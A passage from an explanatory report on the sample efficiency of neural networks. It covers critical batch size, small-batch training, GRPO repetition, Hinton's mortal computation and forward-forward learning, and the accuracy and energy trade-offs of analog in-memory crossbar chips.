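Hooker suspects that hardware is now holding back other ideas. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope with rotated objects, run reasonably well on conventional processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Hooker points out that brains learn from far fewer labelled examples, using local changes and without running the whole network on every input. Zador and colleagues similarly complain that nearly all of the industry's investment goes into transformers trained on large fixed datasets with dense, synchronised GPU computing.

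*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also shape hardware design by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. The H100 is a partial example. In 2020 Hooker noted that chips could not take advantage of networks with scattered zero weights and predicted that manufacturers would fix this. The H100 can skip zeros, but only when they fall in a regular pattern. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well, though it may hold back others, such as models that write by gradually refining a whole passage.

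Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The history also contains little about sample efficiency. GPUs let researchers train deeper networks on more examples, which is different from learning more from each example. Capsule networks are more relevant, since a network that can account for rotation should not need images of an object from every angle, but Hooker reports no measured reduction in training data.

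### How much data a large batch wastes

The direct loss of sample efficiency from batching is much easier to measure. Backpropagation produces a gradient, the set of changes to the weights that would reduce the error fastest. A gradient from one example is noisy because examples differ, and averaging over B examples divides the variance of that noise by B. An extra example makes the update noticeably more reliable when the batch is small, but adds almost nothing when the batch is very large, because the average is already accurate.

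McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how far the error falls if the learner takes the best possible step along a noisy gradient:

fall in error = largest possible fall ÷ (1 + B_noise/B)

The largest possible fall is what a perfect gradient would achieve. B_noise is roughly the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When B equals B_noise, each update makes half the possible progress. Over a whole training run, the number of updates needed to reach a given performance is then

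S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

S_min is the number needed with perfect gradients, and B_crit, the critical batch size, is approximately the average of B_noise over the run. Each update uses B examples, so multiplying both sides by B gives the number of examples:

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit), where E_min = S_min × B_crit

| Batch size as a multiple of the critical size | Examples, relative to the minimum | Updates, relative to the minimum |
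|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.01 |

Training at the critical batch size therefore doubles the data needed. Removing that waste would reduce the 110,000-fold gap between Llama 3 and a 12-year-old to 55,000-fold. Batch size could explain the whole gap only if developers used batches about 110,000 times the critical size. They would have little reason to, because increasing the batch beyond about ten times the critical size barely reduces the number of updates.

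McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions", but the relation fitted most of their training runs well. B_noise also predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, on tasks where that size ranged from 20 images to more than 10 million game observations.

For language models, the critical batch size changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes measuring it by restarting training from a saved point with various batch sizes and finding the largest that still reaches the same loss after the same number of tokens. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* also reports training a model of 1 billion weights to a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates by starting with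 small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew.

The critical size depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the network, according to *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fitted formula, with D as the number of training tokens:

B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47

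For Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, this formula gives a critical batch size of about 36 million tokens, so its batches of 16 million would have raised the data needed by about 45%. For the 100 million words a 12-year-old may have heard, the critical size is about 150,000 tokens. A single GPU needs only a few hundred tokens at a time, so it could train on that much language while wasting almost no data. Both results are extrapolations, since the 2025 paper used the formula for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens.

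Some developers accept a larger loss of sample efficiency. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) studies models that predict what customers will do next, and estimates the critical batch size for prediction error at about 570 examples. At the largest batch tested, 2,048, the relation implies that training needs 4.6 times the minimum data. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 did not reduce the number of updates needed to reach a given recommendation quality.

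### Training with small batches

If large batches greatly reduce sample efficiency, a network should learn much more from the same data when trained in small batches. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 passages, each 512 tokens long. They tuned the settings separately for each batch size and tried four optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes in the weights. All four did best with the smallest batch. Even plain gradient descent, which keeps no record of earlier gradients, was competitive at that size.

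Earlier researchers had found that small batches gave worse results. Marek and colleagues attribute this to how those researchers set up Adam, a widely used optimizer that keeps a running average of squared gradients. If that average spans the same number of updates whatever the batch size, it covers too little text when batches are small. Making the average span a fixed number of tokens solved the problem.

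A model with 1.3 billion weights performed better when trained on one passage at a time than with a standard recipe using batches of 512, although the researchers lacked the resources to tune the standard recipe. With 124 million weights and tuned learning rates, the two methods performed equally well. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that the best loss changed by no more than 0.004 between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. Small batches thus match or slightly outperform large ones on the same text, as the critical-batch relation predicts.

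In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that large batches can even save data. They studied training with a constant learning rate (the setting that controls how far the weights move at each update), which many developers now use for most of a run. Small batches needed less text than large ones to reach a fairly high loss, but more to reach a low one. The most data-efficient batch size grew as training went on, and a schedule that raised it from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower loss than a fixed 4 million.

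However, Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size in the experiments behind their formula, whereas the original relation assumes the best rate for each. If the rate is too high for a small batch, the weights jitter around a good solution without settling. The kind of tuning that Marek and colleagues did might therefore remove some of the large batches' advantage.

### Whether chips have hidden a better algorithm

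All these experiments changed the batch size but kept familiar networks and training methods. They therefore don't test whether chips suited to large batches have indirectly kept researchers from developing an algorithm that learns much more from single events.

The choice of optimizers is a small example of such selection. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five optimizers separately at each of several batch sizes and trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens. The optimizer SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million Shampoo was best and SOAP came third. Optimizers that correct more aggressively for the shape of the error surface can make faster progress but also amplify noise, so they may do better with large batches, which average the noise away. Researchers who test at only one batch size can therefore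 choose an optimizer that is not the best at other sizes.

At the largest batch, SOAP's loss was only 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training on roughly 7% more text would make up that difference. If hardware is responsible for a gap in sample efficiency of many thousandfold, it must have kept researchers from something much more unusual than a different optimizer.

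To look for such an algorithm, researchers could run candidates on GPUs despite the poor fit and plot performance against the number of examples. At the scale of a child's language this is affordable. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights takes up 248 megabytes. Updating it after every token means reading the weights twice and writing them once, or 744 megabytes of traffic, which takes an H100 about 0.22 milliseconds. For 100 million words, or 133 million tokens, the total is

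133 million × 0.22 milliseconds ≈ 8 hours

Practical overheads would lengthen this, but a university laboratory could still run the experiment. A network with 100 trillion weights, about as many as the brain has synapses, would fill the memory of 2,500 H100s. Even if communication between them took no time, the same training would last about 110 days. A large company could run that once but could not try hundreds of variants.

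The indirect claim is therefore most plausible for algorithms whose advantage appears only in very large networks. This is a real possibility, because deep learning looked unpromising until researchers could train bigger networks. Good evidence for the claim would be a learning rule that GPUs run badly but that saves more data as networks grow. The claim would be much weaker if many rules that GPUs run badly did no better than standard methods when trained on the same amount of data, across a wide range of network sizes.

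Most of the known ways to save data suit GPUs. Kim and colleagues trained groups of networks, and Dreamer 4 practised inside predicted video. Both methods involve large matrix multiplications. EMPA, a program that learned simple games about as fast as people, instead searches through possible rules, but it owed much of its learning speed to assumptions its designers built in.

### Hundreds of attempts at one task

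Language models now learn many skills through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and this stage depends even more on repetition. Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

The main reason is that each attempt provides little feedback. A model may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem, after which a program checks the answer and returns a single score. The score does not show which steps were right. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore has the model attempt the same task many times and compares the results:

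advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. Useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, so with enough attempts they stand out from steps that appeared by chance.

Hard tasks need large groups of attempts, because if every attempt in a group fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no success, while a group of 500 has less than a 1% chance.

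McCandlish and colleagues expected gradients to be noisier in reinforcement learning for similar reasons, especially when rewards are rare or arrive long after the actions that earned them. For the full five-against-five version of the video game Dota 2, they measured a noise scale of at least 10 million observations.

GPUs make it practical to learn from a score over many attempts, because a few hundred attempts running in parallel can share each fetch of the weights from memory. A chip with no memory bottleneck would not make the score any more informative.

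A model also needs some chance of success before it can improve by trial and error, which is one reason developers hire so many experts to write examples. Patel stresses how narrow the lessons from these examples are. For instance, companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic legal reviews of company mergers. In robotics, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended tasks.

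Patel uses these examples to argue against the idea that pretraining only makes up for what people inherit through evolution. If that idea were right, a pretrained model should learn further skills with about as little practice as an educated adult. The argument is reasonable for skills that a model has to store in its weights, but Patel does not measure how much practice a person and a model need to reach the same standard.

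Patel also gives an economic reason for the heavy use of data. A developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even very inefficient learning can be profitable. Companies might therefore neglect data-saving algorithms whatever hardware they use. There is evidence that more data-efficient algorithms exist for this stage. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, distilling in-context learning into the weights beat standard reinforcement learning with far fewer interactions, and the saving came from changing the training method.

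## Hinton's proposal to let learned knowledge depend on its hardware

Hooker complains that the available chips favour some algorithms over others. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, questions a more basic feature of digital computers, their ability to run the same program identically on any machine. In the alternative, which he calls mortal computation, what a machine learns depends on the particular hardware that learned it and is lost when that hardware fails. He presents this as a way to save energy. He also came to believe that digital machines are probably better than brains at acquiring knowledge.

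### Giving up identical hardware

Hinton set out the argument in a lecture at Cambridge in May 2023. The abstract appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), and its steps are:

1. Engineers designed digital computers so that people could tell them exactly what to do. The same program must give the same result on different machines, which requires a lot of energy and precise fabrication.
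2. A computer that learns from examples does not need exact instructions, so its software need not be separable from its hardware.
3. Such a computer could use very low-power analog parts and exploit the quirks of each one.
4. It would need a learning procedure that works without a good model of those quirks.
5. What it learned would suit only its own parts, and would die with them.

Suppose the strength of an analog connection is its stored setting multiplied by a factor g, which varies from part to part. If g is 0.8 on one chip and the network needs a strength of 0.6, learning adjusts the setting to 0.75. Nobody has to know g, because learning continues until the output is right. But copying that setting to a chip where g is 1.2 gives a strength of 0.9. With errors like this in billions of connections, the second chip would probably be useless.

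Parts that don't have to match are also easier to make. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture in Hobart, Hinton describes low energy use and ease of fabrication as the benefits of giving up immortality. The benefits listed there do not include learning from fewer examples.

The better engineers could read such a chip, the less mortal it would be. In *Hinton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the gears to ascension (2023) accepts that an exact copy would not behave exactly like the original but expects that much of the knowledge could still be recovered. In the example above, an engineer who measured g on both chips would store 0.5 on the second one and get the right strength. A real chip would be harder to copy, because what it learned may rely on leakage or interference between neighbouring parts, which the settings do not record. The post suggests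 scanning the chip, training another AI system to convert the scan into settings for new hardware, and then correcting the remaining errors by distillation. This is a conjecture, but it makes mortality a matter of degree, which depends on how much performance a copy loses and how much retraining is needed to restore it.

The same author thinks in-memory computing would be enough to provide the benefits Hinton wants, without mortality. Mead's proposed analog chip would use in-memory computing, and its knowledge would not be tied to one chip because it would run weights from ordinary training.

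### Learning without a model of the hardware

Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the error instead of measuring it. In a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton explains that this is possible because the strength of every connection in a computer is known, and everything that happens after an image goes in is deterministic. A chip made from noisy, mismatched parts meets neither condition.

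To send an error signal back one layer, the procedure multiplies it by the strength of each connection and by the slope of the unit's response, which is how much its output changes for a small change in input. If the true product is 20% larger than the assumed one at each of ten layers, the signal at the first layer is wrong by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Random mismatches partly cancel across many connections, but the corrections still drift away from the ones that would reduce the network's error.

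Another difficulty is that each layer has to store its activity until the error signal comes back. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton argues that this rules out backpropagation through time, the version used for sequences, in a system that processes video as it arrives. New images would enter the early layers before the network had finished learning from the old ones.

Testing a small change to each connection's weight separately needs no model of the hardware and would work on any hardware. But backpropagation is about a billion times faster for a network with a billion connections, as Hinton tells the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. Testing one change per connection on a hundred images each would take 100 billion forward passes in such a network.

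Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, published in 2022, avoids both the backward pass and the one-at-a-time tests. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), a study of how these networks behave in training, describes it as two forward passes with a separate objective for each layer. A common version for recognising images works like this:

1. The network receives an image with its correct label, and each layer adjusts its weights to respond more strongly.
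2. It receives an image with a wrong label, and each layer adjusts its weights to respond less strongly.
3. To classify a new image, it tries every label and chooses the one that produces the strongest total response.

A layer's response, called its goodness, is usually the sum of its squared outputs:

G = y₁² + y₂² + …

The layer converts this into a probability that the label is correct, where θ is a threshold:

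p = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − G))

Each layer passes on only the relative sizes of its outputs, so the next layer cannot reuse their total. No error signal travels between layers, so two layers can still learn with an unknown analog circuit between them. Equilibrium propagation, another procedure proposed for analog hardware, instead uses the circuit's own physics to find the corrections to the weights.

Researchers have mostly tested forward-forward on standard image collections, where it and backpropagation learn from the same pictures. The two are nearly equal in accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) reports that forward-forward's accuracy is 10 to 20 percentage points lower than backpropagation's.

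Newer versions have narrowed the gap with backpropagation. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, its network scored 63.5%, compared with 70.7% for backpropagation. The method in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026), which also measures how features vary together, reached 70.8% on CIFAR-100, slightly above its backpropagation baseline of 70.2%.

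Deep networks and larger images remain difficult for forward-forward training. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026), a deeper network scored 7 points lower than a shallower one on CIFAR-10 and 12.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that backpropagation adjusts early layers using error signals from later ones, while each forward-forward layer is trained on its own objective. The paper's method reached 49.4% on ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in a hundred classes, compared with 73.0% for the covariance method. On the full thousand-class ImageNet, *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) lists a variant that reached 25.7% when trained from scratch. The same type of network exceeds 70% when trained with backpropagation.

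Forward-forward does not save energy on ordinary hardware either. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) found that it took 4.1 to 7.4 times as long as backpropagation and used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy, with accuracy up to 1.1 points lower. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) also found similar accuracy on simple images but much slower learning. These measurements don't show how it would perform on the analog chips Hinton had in mind. The 2025 paper on binary stochastic networks, whose units randomly output 0 or 1, estimates that this design cuts energy use by a factor of 10 to 100, with little further loss of accuracy.

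The accuracy scores are more relevant to the data gap. If forward-forward learned more from each image, it should be more accurate than backpropagation when both train on the same images. It is usually less accurate, and where it is more accurate, the difference is small.

### Sharing weights and teaching by imitation

Hinton's case for digital machines rests largely on their ability to share what they learn. Identical copies of a model can each process different data, work out how they would change their weights, and then all apply the average:

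new weight = old weight + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) ÷ n

Here Δ₁ is the change the first copy would make on its own, and n is the number of copies. Each copy then benefits from what all the others saw. In another lecture, summarised by Stellar Moments, Hinton compares this to a thousand students who each take a different course and end up knowing the content of all thousand.

Mortal machines cannot do this, because the same setting has a different effect on each of them. In the earlier example, a setting of 0.75 on the first chip produces a strength of 0.6, as does a setting of 0.5 on the second. The average setting, 0.625, produces a strength of 0.5 on the first chip and 0.75 on the second. Brains are even less compatible, since no two have the same wiring. One analog computer would therefore have to teach another by distillation, a kind of education that Hinton's Cambridge abstract calls "a slow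 and painful process".

Hinton compares the two methods by the number of bits they transfer. A sentence carries about 100 bits. Two digital models that average their connection strengths can share a billion bits, ten million times as many. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits, which raises the ratio to ten billion. This explains why he describes the advantage as anything from "millions" of times, in the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, to "billions". A teacher who speaks 200 words a minute in 15-word sentences conveys about 22 bits a second and would need some 1,400 years to convey a trillion bits.

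These figures measure the bits sent, which can differ greatly from the knowledge gained. Much of a weight change is noise from the particular examples a copy saw, whereas a short sentence can immediately change what a listener does. Distillation between machines can also be much faster than speech, because the teacher can supply a probability for every possible answer. Kim and colleagues' distilled language model kept most of its teachers' advantage. Mortal computers might therefore teach each other faster than people do, though not as fast as digital copies can average their weights.

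Sharing weights does not improve sample efficiency. If 10,000 copies each process one example and average their changes, the result is the same as one update from a batch of 10,000, and training with large batches tends to need more examples overall. In the abstract for his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton gives weight sharing as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. That explains how a model gets through so much data but leaves open how much it learns from each example.

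Mortality could greatly increase the data a group of machines needs. If a skill takes N examples to learn, one digital machine can learn it and 999 others can copy its weights, so the group needs only N examples in total. A thousand mortal machines need up to 1,000 × N, though teaching one another could reduce that number. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that such machines would be widely used unless they cost several orders of magnitude less than conventional ones.

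### Knowledge per connection

Hinton changed his mind about brains while working on analog computing. In a panel discussion published by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, he recalls assuming for fifty years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better. That spring, he realised that digital models trained with backpropagation might be better than brains, because they "pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights". He came to think that digital intelligence was probably a better form of intelligence, but used too much energy to have evolved.

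In the StarTalk interview, Hinton compares the two kinds of learner using round numbers:

| | Brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 100 trillion | About 1 trillion |
| Experience | About 2 billion seconds | Thousands of times more |
| Connections per unit of experience | About 50,000 | About 1 or fewer |

The last row divides the first row by the second. For the model, it uses the figure Hinton gives Mounk, "trillions of examples". Elsewhere Hinton says that such models know thousands of times more than a person. If so, each of their connections holds at least 100,000 times as much knowledge as a connection in the brain.

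This is compatible with brains needing fewer examples, because knowledge per connection and knowledge per example are different quantities. A model with few connections and a lot of data has to find compact patterns that account for many examples. Hinton thinks backpropagation is extremely good at this. A brain has many connections and little experience, so it can use many connections to store each event but has to learn as much as possible from it. He gives this difference as one reason to think the brain may not use backpropagation.

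The round numbers don't show that brains learn more from each example. If a model has had thousands of times a person's experience and knows thousands of times as much, it has learned about the same amount per unit of experience. The measured gap in language experience is much larger than a few thousandfold, which suggests that people learn more from each example. But there is no common unit for measuring knowledge of Slovenian tax deadlines, one of Hinton's examples of what GPT-5 can answer, and knowledge of how to ride a bicycle.

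Backpropagation can also work when connections greatly outnumber examples. In the AIhub interview, Hinton estimates that a person's eyes fix on something 5 to 10 billion times in a lifetime, so the brain has at least 10,000 synapses per fixation. To imitate that ratio, he trained a network of roughly half a billion weights on the 60,000 images in MNIST. He says the network learned well because it quickly stopped making errors on the training images and then stopped changing. He does not say that it needed fewer images than a smaller network would.

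### From mortality to fewer examples

Mortality alone does not reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If an engineer programmed a GPU to erase its weights whenever someone tried to copy them, the GPU would be mortal but would still need just as much training data. Conversely, a person whose brain could be copied perfectly would not need trillions of words to learn a language.

The argument that mortal hardware would improve sample efficiency also requires that the learning rules suited to it extract more from each example than backpropagation does. Hinton treats this only as a possibility. He tells Mounk that the brain may get its gradients in another way "that might let you learn faster", but thinks it is more promising at present for AI systems to generate their own training data, as AlphaZero did by playing itself. He also states in his lecture abstracts that backpropagation scales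 much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware, and the forward-forward results support this.

Mortality could still help explain why brains are sample-efficient. An animal cannot copy another's connections, so evolution would favour learning rules and priors that let it learn a lot from one lifetime's experience. This is a good reason to look for such rules in brains, but an analog chip would not necessarily have them.

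At the CBMM panel, Hinton attributed much of humans' sample efficiency to priors. He argued that people had been comparing how much an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network learn from a little data, and that the difference is much smaller when the undergraduate is compared with a large language model. He saw no reason why digital machines could not have equally rich priors. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since supported his view for short games, but not for skills that a model must store in its weights.

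At the same panel, Hinton connected hardware to learning more directly by discussing fast weights. These are connection strengths that change temporarily in response to recent input, alongside the slower weights that hold long-term knowledge. They could let a network remember a single event in its connections. GPUs run fast weights inefficiently because they process inputs in batches that share the same weights, and fast weights differ for each input. Hinton expects people may use fast weights once hardware stores weights as conductances, which determine how easily current flows. That hardware would only make fast weights more efficient to run.

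Hardware noise could conceivably help too. Hinton says that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, came partly from thinking about neurons that fail to fire when they should. But dropout runs on digital computers, which can add useful noise without making what they learn depend on particular hardware.

In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) defend a stronger version of Hinton's idea. They agree that a mortal program is inseparable from its hardware, and they also argue that intelligent behaviour is closely tied to surviving in an environment that could destroy the agent. They suggest that building artificial general intelligence may require machines that are mortal in this sense.

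Their argument also offers a possible link between energy and data. It starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E ≥ k_B × T × ln 2

T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Learning changes what a system stores, so it unavoidably uses energy. According to Friston's free energy principle, a living system reduces its variational free energy, which is roughly how badly its internal model accounts for what it senses. Ororbia and Friston cite a result that this quantity and thermodynamic free energy reach their minimum at the same point. They conclude that "to be Bayes optimal is to be thermodynamically efficient" and vice versa. A Bayes-optimal learner makes the best possible use of its data, given its prior. If the equivalence held for real machines, a chip that used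 less energy would therefore also learn more from each example.

However, the equivalence applies only to systems whose physical changes are themselves the inference. Ororbia and Friston say that a digital computer simulating inference has additional energy costs, mainly because moving data takes nearly 100 times as much power as calculating with it. Such a simulation can be statistically efficient and still waste energy, because Bayes' rule doesn't account for the energy used to calculate it. An example is EMPA, the game-learning program that applied Bayes' rule on an ordinary computer.

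Brains and GPUs also both operate too far above the thermodynamic limit for it to explain the difference between them. An H100 running at 700 watts uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation at full speed. A 20-watt brain with 100 trillion synapses, each active about once a second, uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per synaptic signal. If each operation or signal counted as erasing one bit, the chip would be about 240 million times above Landauer's minimum and the brain about 70 million times. These figures differ by a factor of three or four, which is much smaller than the data gap for language.

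Ororbia and Friston's emphasis on embodiment suggests a more plausible way to learn from less data. They argue that a mortal computer helps generate the information it processes, because its actions affect what it senses next. A learner that chooses its experience can look for whatever would teach it most, as EMPA did. But EMPA had no body to keep alive, and a digital robot could explore in the same way, so this kind of learning doesn't require a mortal computer.

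## Memory chips that multiply with currents

Hinton's mortal computers would store their weights as conductances. IBM and others have built chips that do this, mostly to run networks that conventional computers have already trained. As with Mead's proposed chip, running a network this way can save energy but doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to train it. The hardware could improve sample efficiency only if the network also learned on it, which researchers have so far achieved only on a small scale.

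### How a crossbar multiplies

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying a list of inputs by a grid of weights. A crossbar is a physical version of that grid. Horizontal wires carry the inputs, vertical wires carry the outputs, and a memory device joins each pair of wires where they cross. As Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analog Foundation Models*, the calculation has five steps:

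1. Before the network runs, a programming circuit sets each device's conductance, G, in proportion to one weight.
2. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage, V, on its row.
3. Each device passes a current I = G × V, which is Ohm's law. This does the multiplication.
4. The currents from all the devices in a column flow into one wire and add up, which is Kirchhoff's current law. This does the sum.
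5. An analog-to-digital converter turns each column's total current back into a number.

Here is an example with two inputs and two outputs. Conductance is in microsiemens (µS), and a 1 µS device passes one microamp (µA) per volt.

| Input | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 20 µS | 10 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 5 µS | 40 µS |

Column 1: 20 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.5 µA

Column 2: 10 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 6 µA

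All four multiplications happen at once, and the weights stay in the devices that store them. A crossbar of 256 by 256 devices does 65,536 multiplications at once. Conductances cannot be negative, so engineers represent each weight with at least two devices and subtract one current from the other. For example, a pair set to 5 and 20 µS acts as a weight of −15.

The devices are often memristors, whose resistance depends on the electrical pulses they have received. In phase-change memory, pulses change how much of a small piece of material is in a crystalline state, which conducts well, rather than a glassy state, which conducts poorly. Resistive memory, or ReRAM, is another type. Both keep their resistance when the power is off.

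### Noise, drift and the price of precision

A crossbar's output is approximate. Programming leaves each device slightly off its target conductance, every reading adds noise, and the conductance of phase-change devices falls over time. The converters also add errors. A 6-bit converter, for example, distinguishes only 64 levels. If one column's current is much larger than the others, the designer can either cut off the large value or space the levels widely and lose the differences between small ones.

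Together these errors can ruin a trained model's accuracy. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on resistive memory with 6-bit converters. One simulated day after programming, the model's average test score had fallen from 74.4% to 27.0%.

Better circuits reduce the errors, but their power and area grow exponentially with precision, according to Büchel and colleagues. If the error is random noise, averaging n readings divides it by √n. Each extra bit of precision requires halving the error, so it takes four times as many readings and four times the energy. A converter that counts through the levels one at a time needs only twice as many steps for each extra bit, because the number of levels doubles.

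| Extra bits of precision | Readings needed to average out noise | Steps for a counting converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 256 |

The energy of a digital multiplier grows much more slowly with precision than that of an analog one. It rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes about four times as much energy. Analog multiplication is therefore attractive only at low precision. Averaging also doesn't correct errors from a device whose conductance has drifted or was wrong from the start. Engineers can reduce those errors by spreading each weight over several devices.

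Neural networks often tolerate low precision. In software tests, IBM researchers found that a speech-recognition network stayed within 1% of its original accuracy as long as they stored each weight with at least about 5.4 bits, or 42 levels (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023, *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*).

### Why a cheap multiplication saves less than it seems to

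Some operations stay digital, including many of the nonlinear functions between layers and usually the attention calculation in a transformer. If multiplication takes a share p of the original energy and becomes s times cheaper, the whole system improves by

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose multiplication accounts for 80% of a system's energy use, and that share is cut by a factor of 100. The system then uses 20% + 0.8% = 20.8% of the original energy, making it about 4.8 times as efficient. Even if multiplication used no energy, the system would be only five times as efficient.

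Measurements show a similar loss. Ambrogio and colleagues report 20.0 trillion operations per joule within a single crossbar on IBM's speech-recognition chip, but 6.94 trillion for the whole system. The lower figure accounts for moving data around the chip, leaving parts of some crossbars unused, and an estimate for digital processing. Digital processing caused only a small part of the loss, because the network needed 325 analog operations for every digital one.

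### IBM's phase-change chips

In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues at IBM (2022) describe a chip whose 64 crossbars hold about 4.2 million weights, each stored in four phase-change devices. They report 92.81% accuracy on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, close to that of the same network in software. For this test the chip ran in a more precise mode, which handles positive and negative values in four separate measurements and performs 2.48 trillion operations per joule. In its less precise mode, the chip can perform 9.76 trillion operations per joule.

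An H100 running at full speed on one-byte numbers does about 2.8 trillion operations per joule, so in its accurate mode the analog chip had no advantage over it, though IBM made the chip with an older manufacturing process. The analog chip compares better when processing one input at a time, because the H100 then spends nearly all its time fetching weights, and a crossbar doesn't have to fetch any.

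The speech-recognition chip of 2023 is larger, with 35 million phase-change devices. Ambrogio and colleagues tested it on two tasks. A small network that recognises spoken keywords was 86.14% accurate, compared with 86.75% in software. A transcription network with 45 million weights needed five chips and got 9.258% of words wrong, compared with 7.452% in software. In an earlier run, drift raised the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points after more than a week without reprogramming.

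The researchers estimate that a complete system would process 14 times as many speech samples per joule as the best entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The chips had no digital processors, so a separate computer handled the digital operations, and the researchers used a simulation to estimate how much energy those operations would use.

Neither chip reduced the number of training examples. The transcription network used weights that MLPerf had published, so it had learned from the same recordings as the software version. For the keyword network, the researchers added a round of training with artificial noise to help it tolerate the hardware.

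### Language models on analog hardware

Büchel and colleagues used the same approach with language models. They applied errors measured on the 64-crossbar chip to two models in simulation, then trained the models to tolerate those errors. In each training step, they added random noise to the weights and then limited how large any weight could become. Limiting the weights helped more than adding noise, because it lets small weights use larger conductances, which are less noisy relative to their size.

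Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by changing how the same calculation is represented on the crossbar. They subtract the average input beforehand and add its known contribution back digitally, so the analog circuits handle only the part that varies. They also mix the values so that no single one is very large. For example, the sum and difference of 10 and 0, each divided by √2, are both about 7.1, which fits a narrower range. A digital circuit can then reverse the mixing exactly.

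| Model | Score on digital hardware | Score with simulated analog errors | Score after adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 20 billion more training tokens |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% | 20 billion more training tokens |
| Phi-4, 14 billion weights | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% | Shifting and mixing the values |

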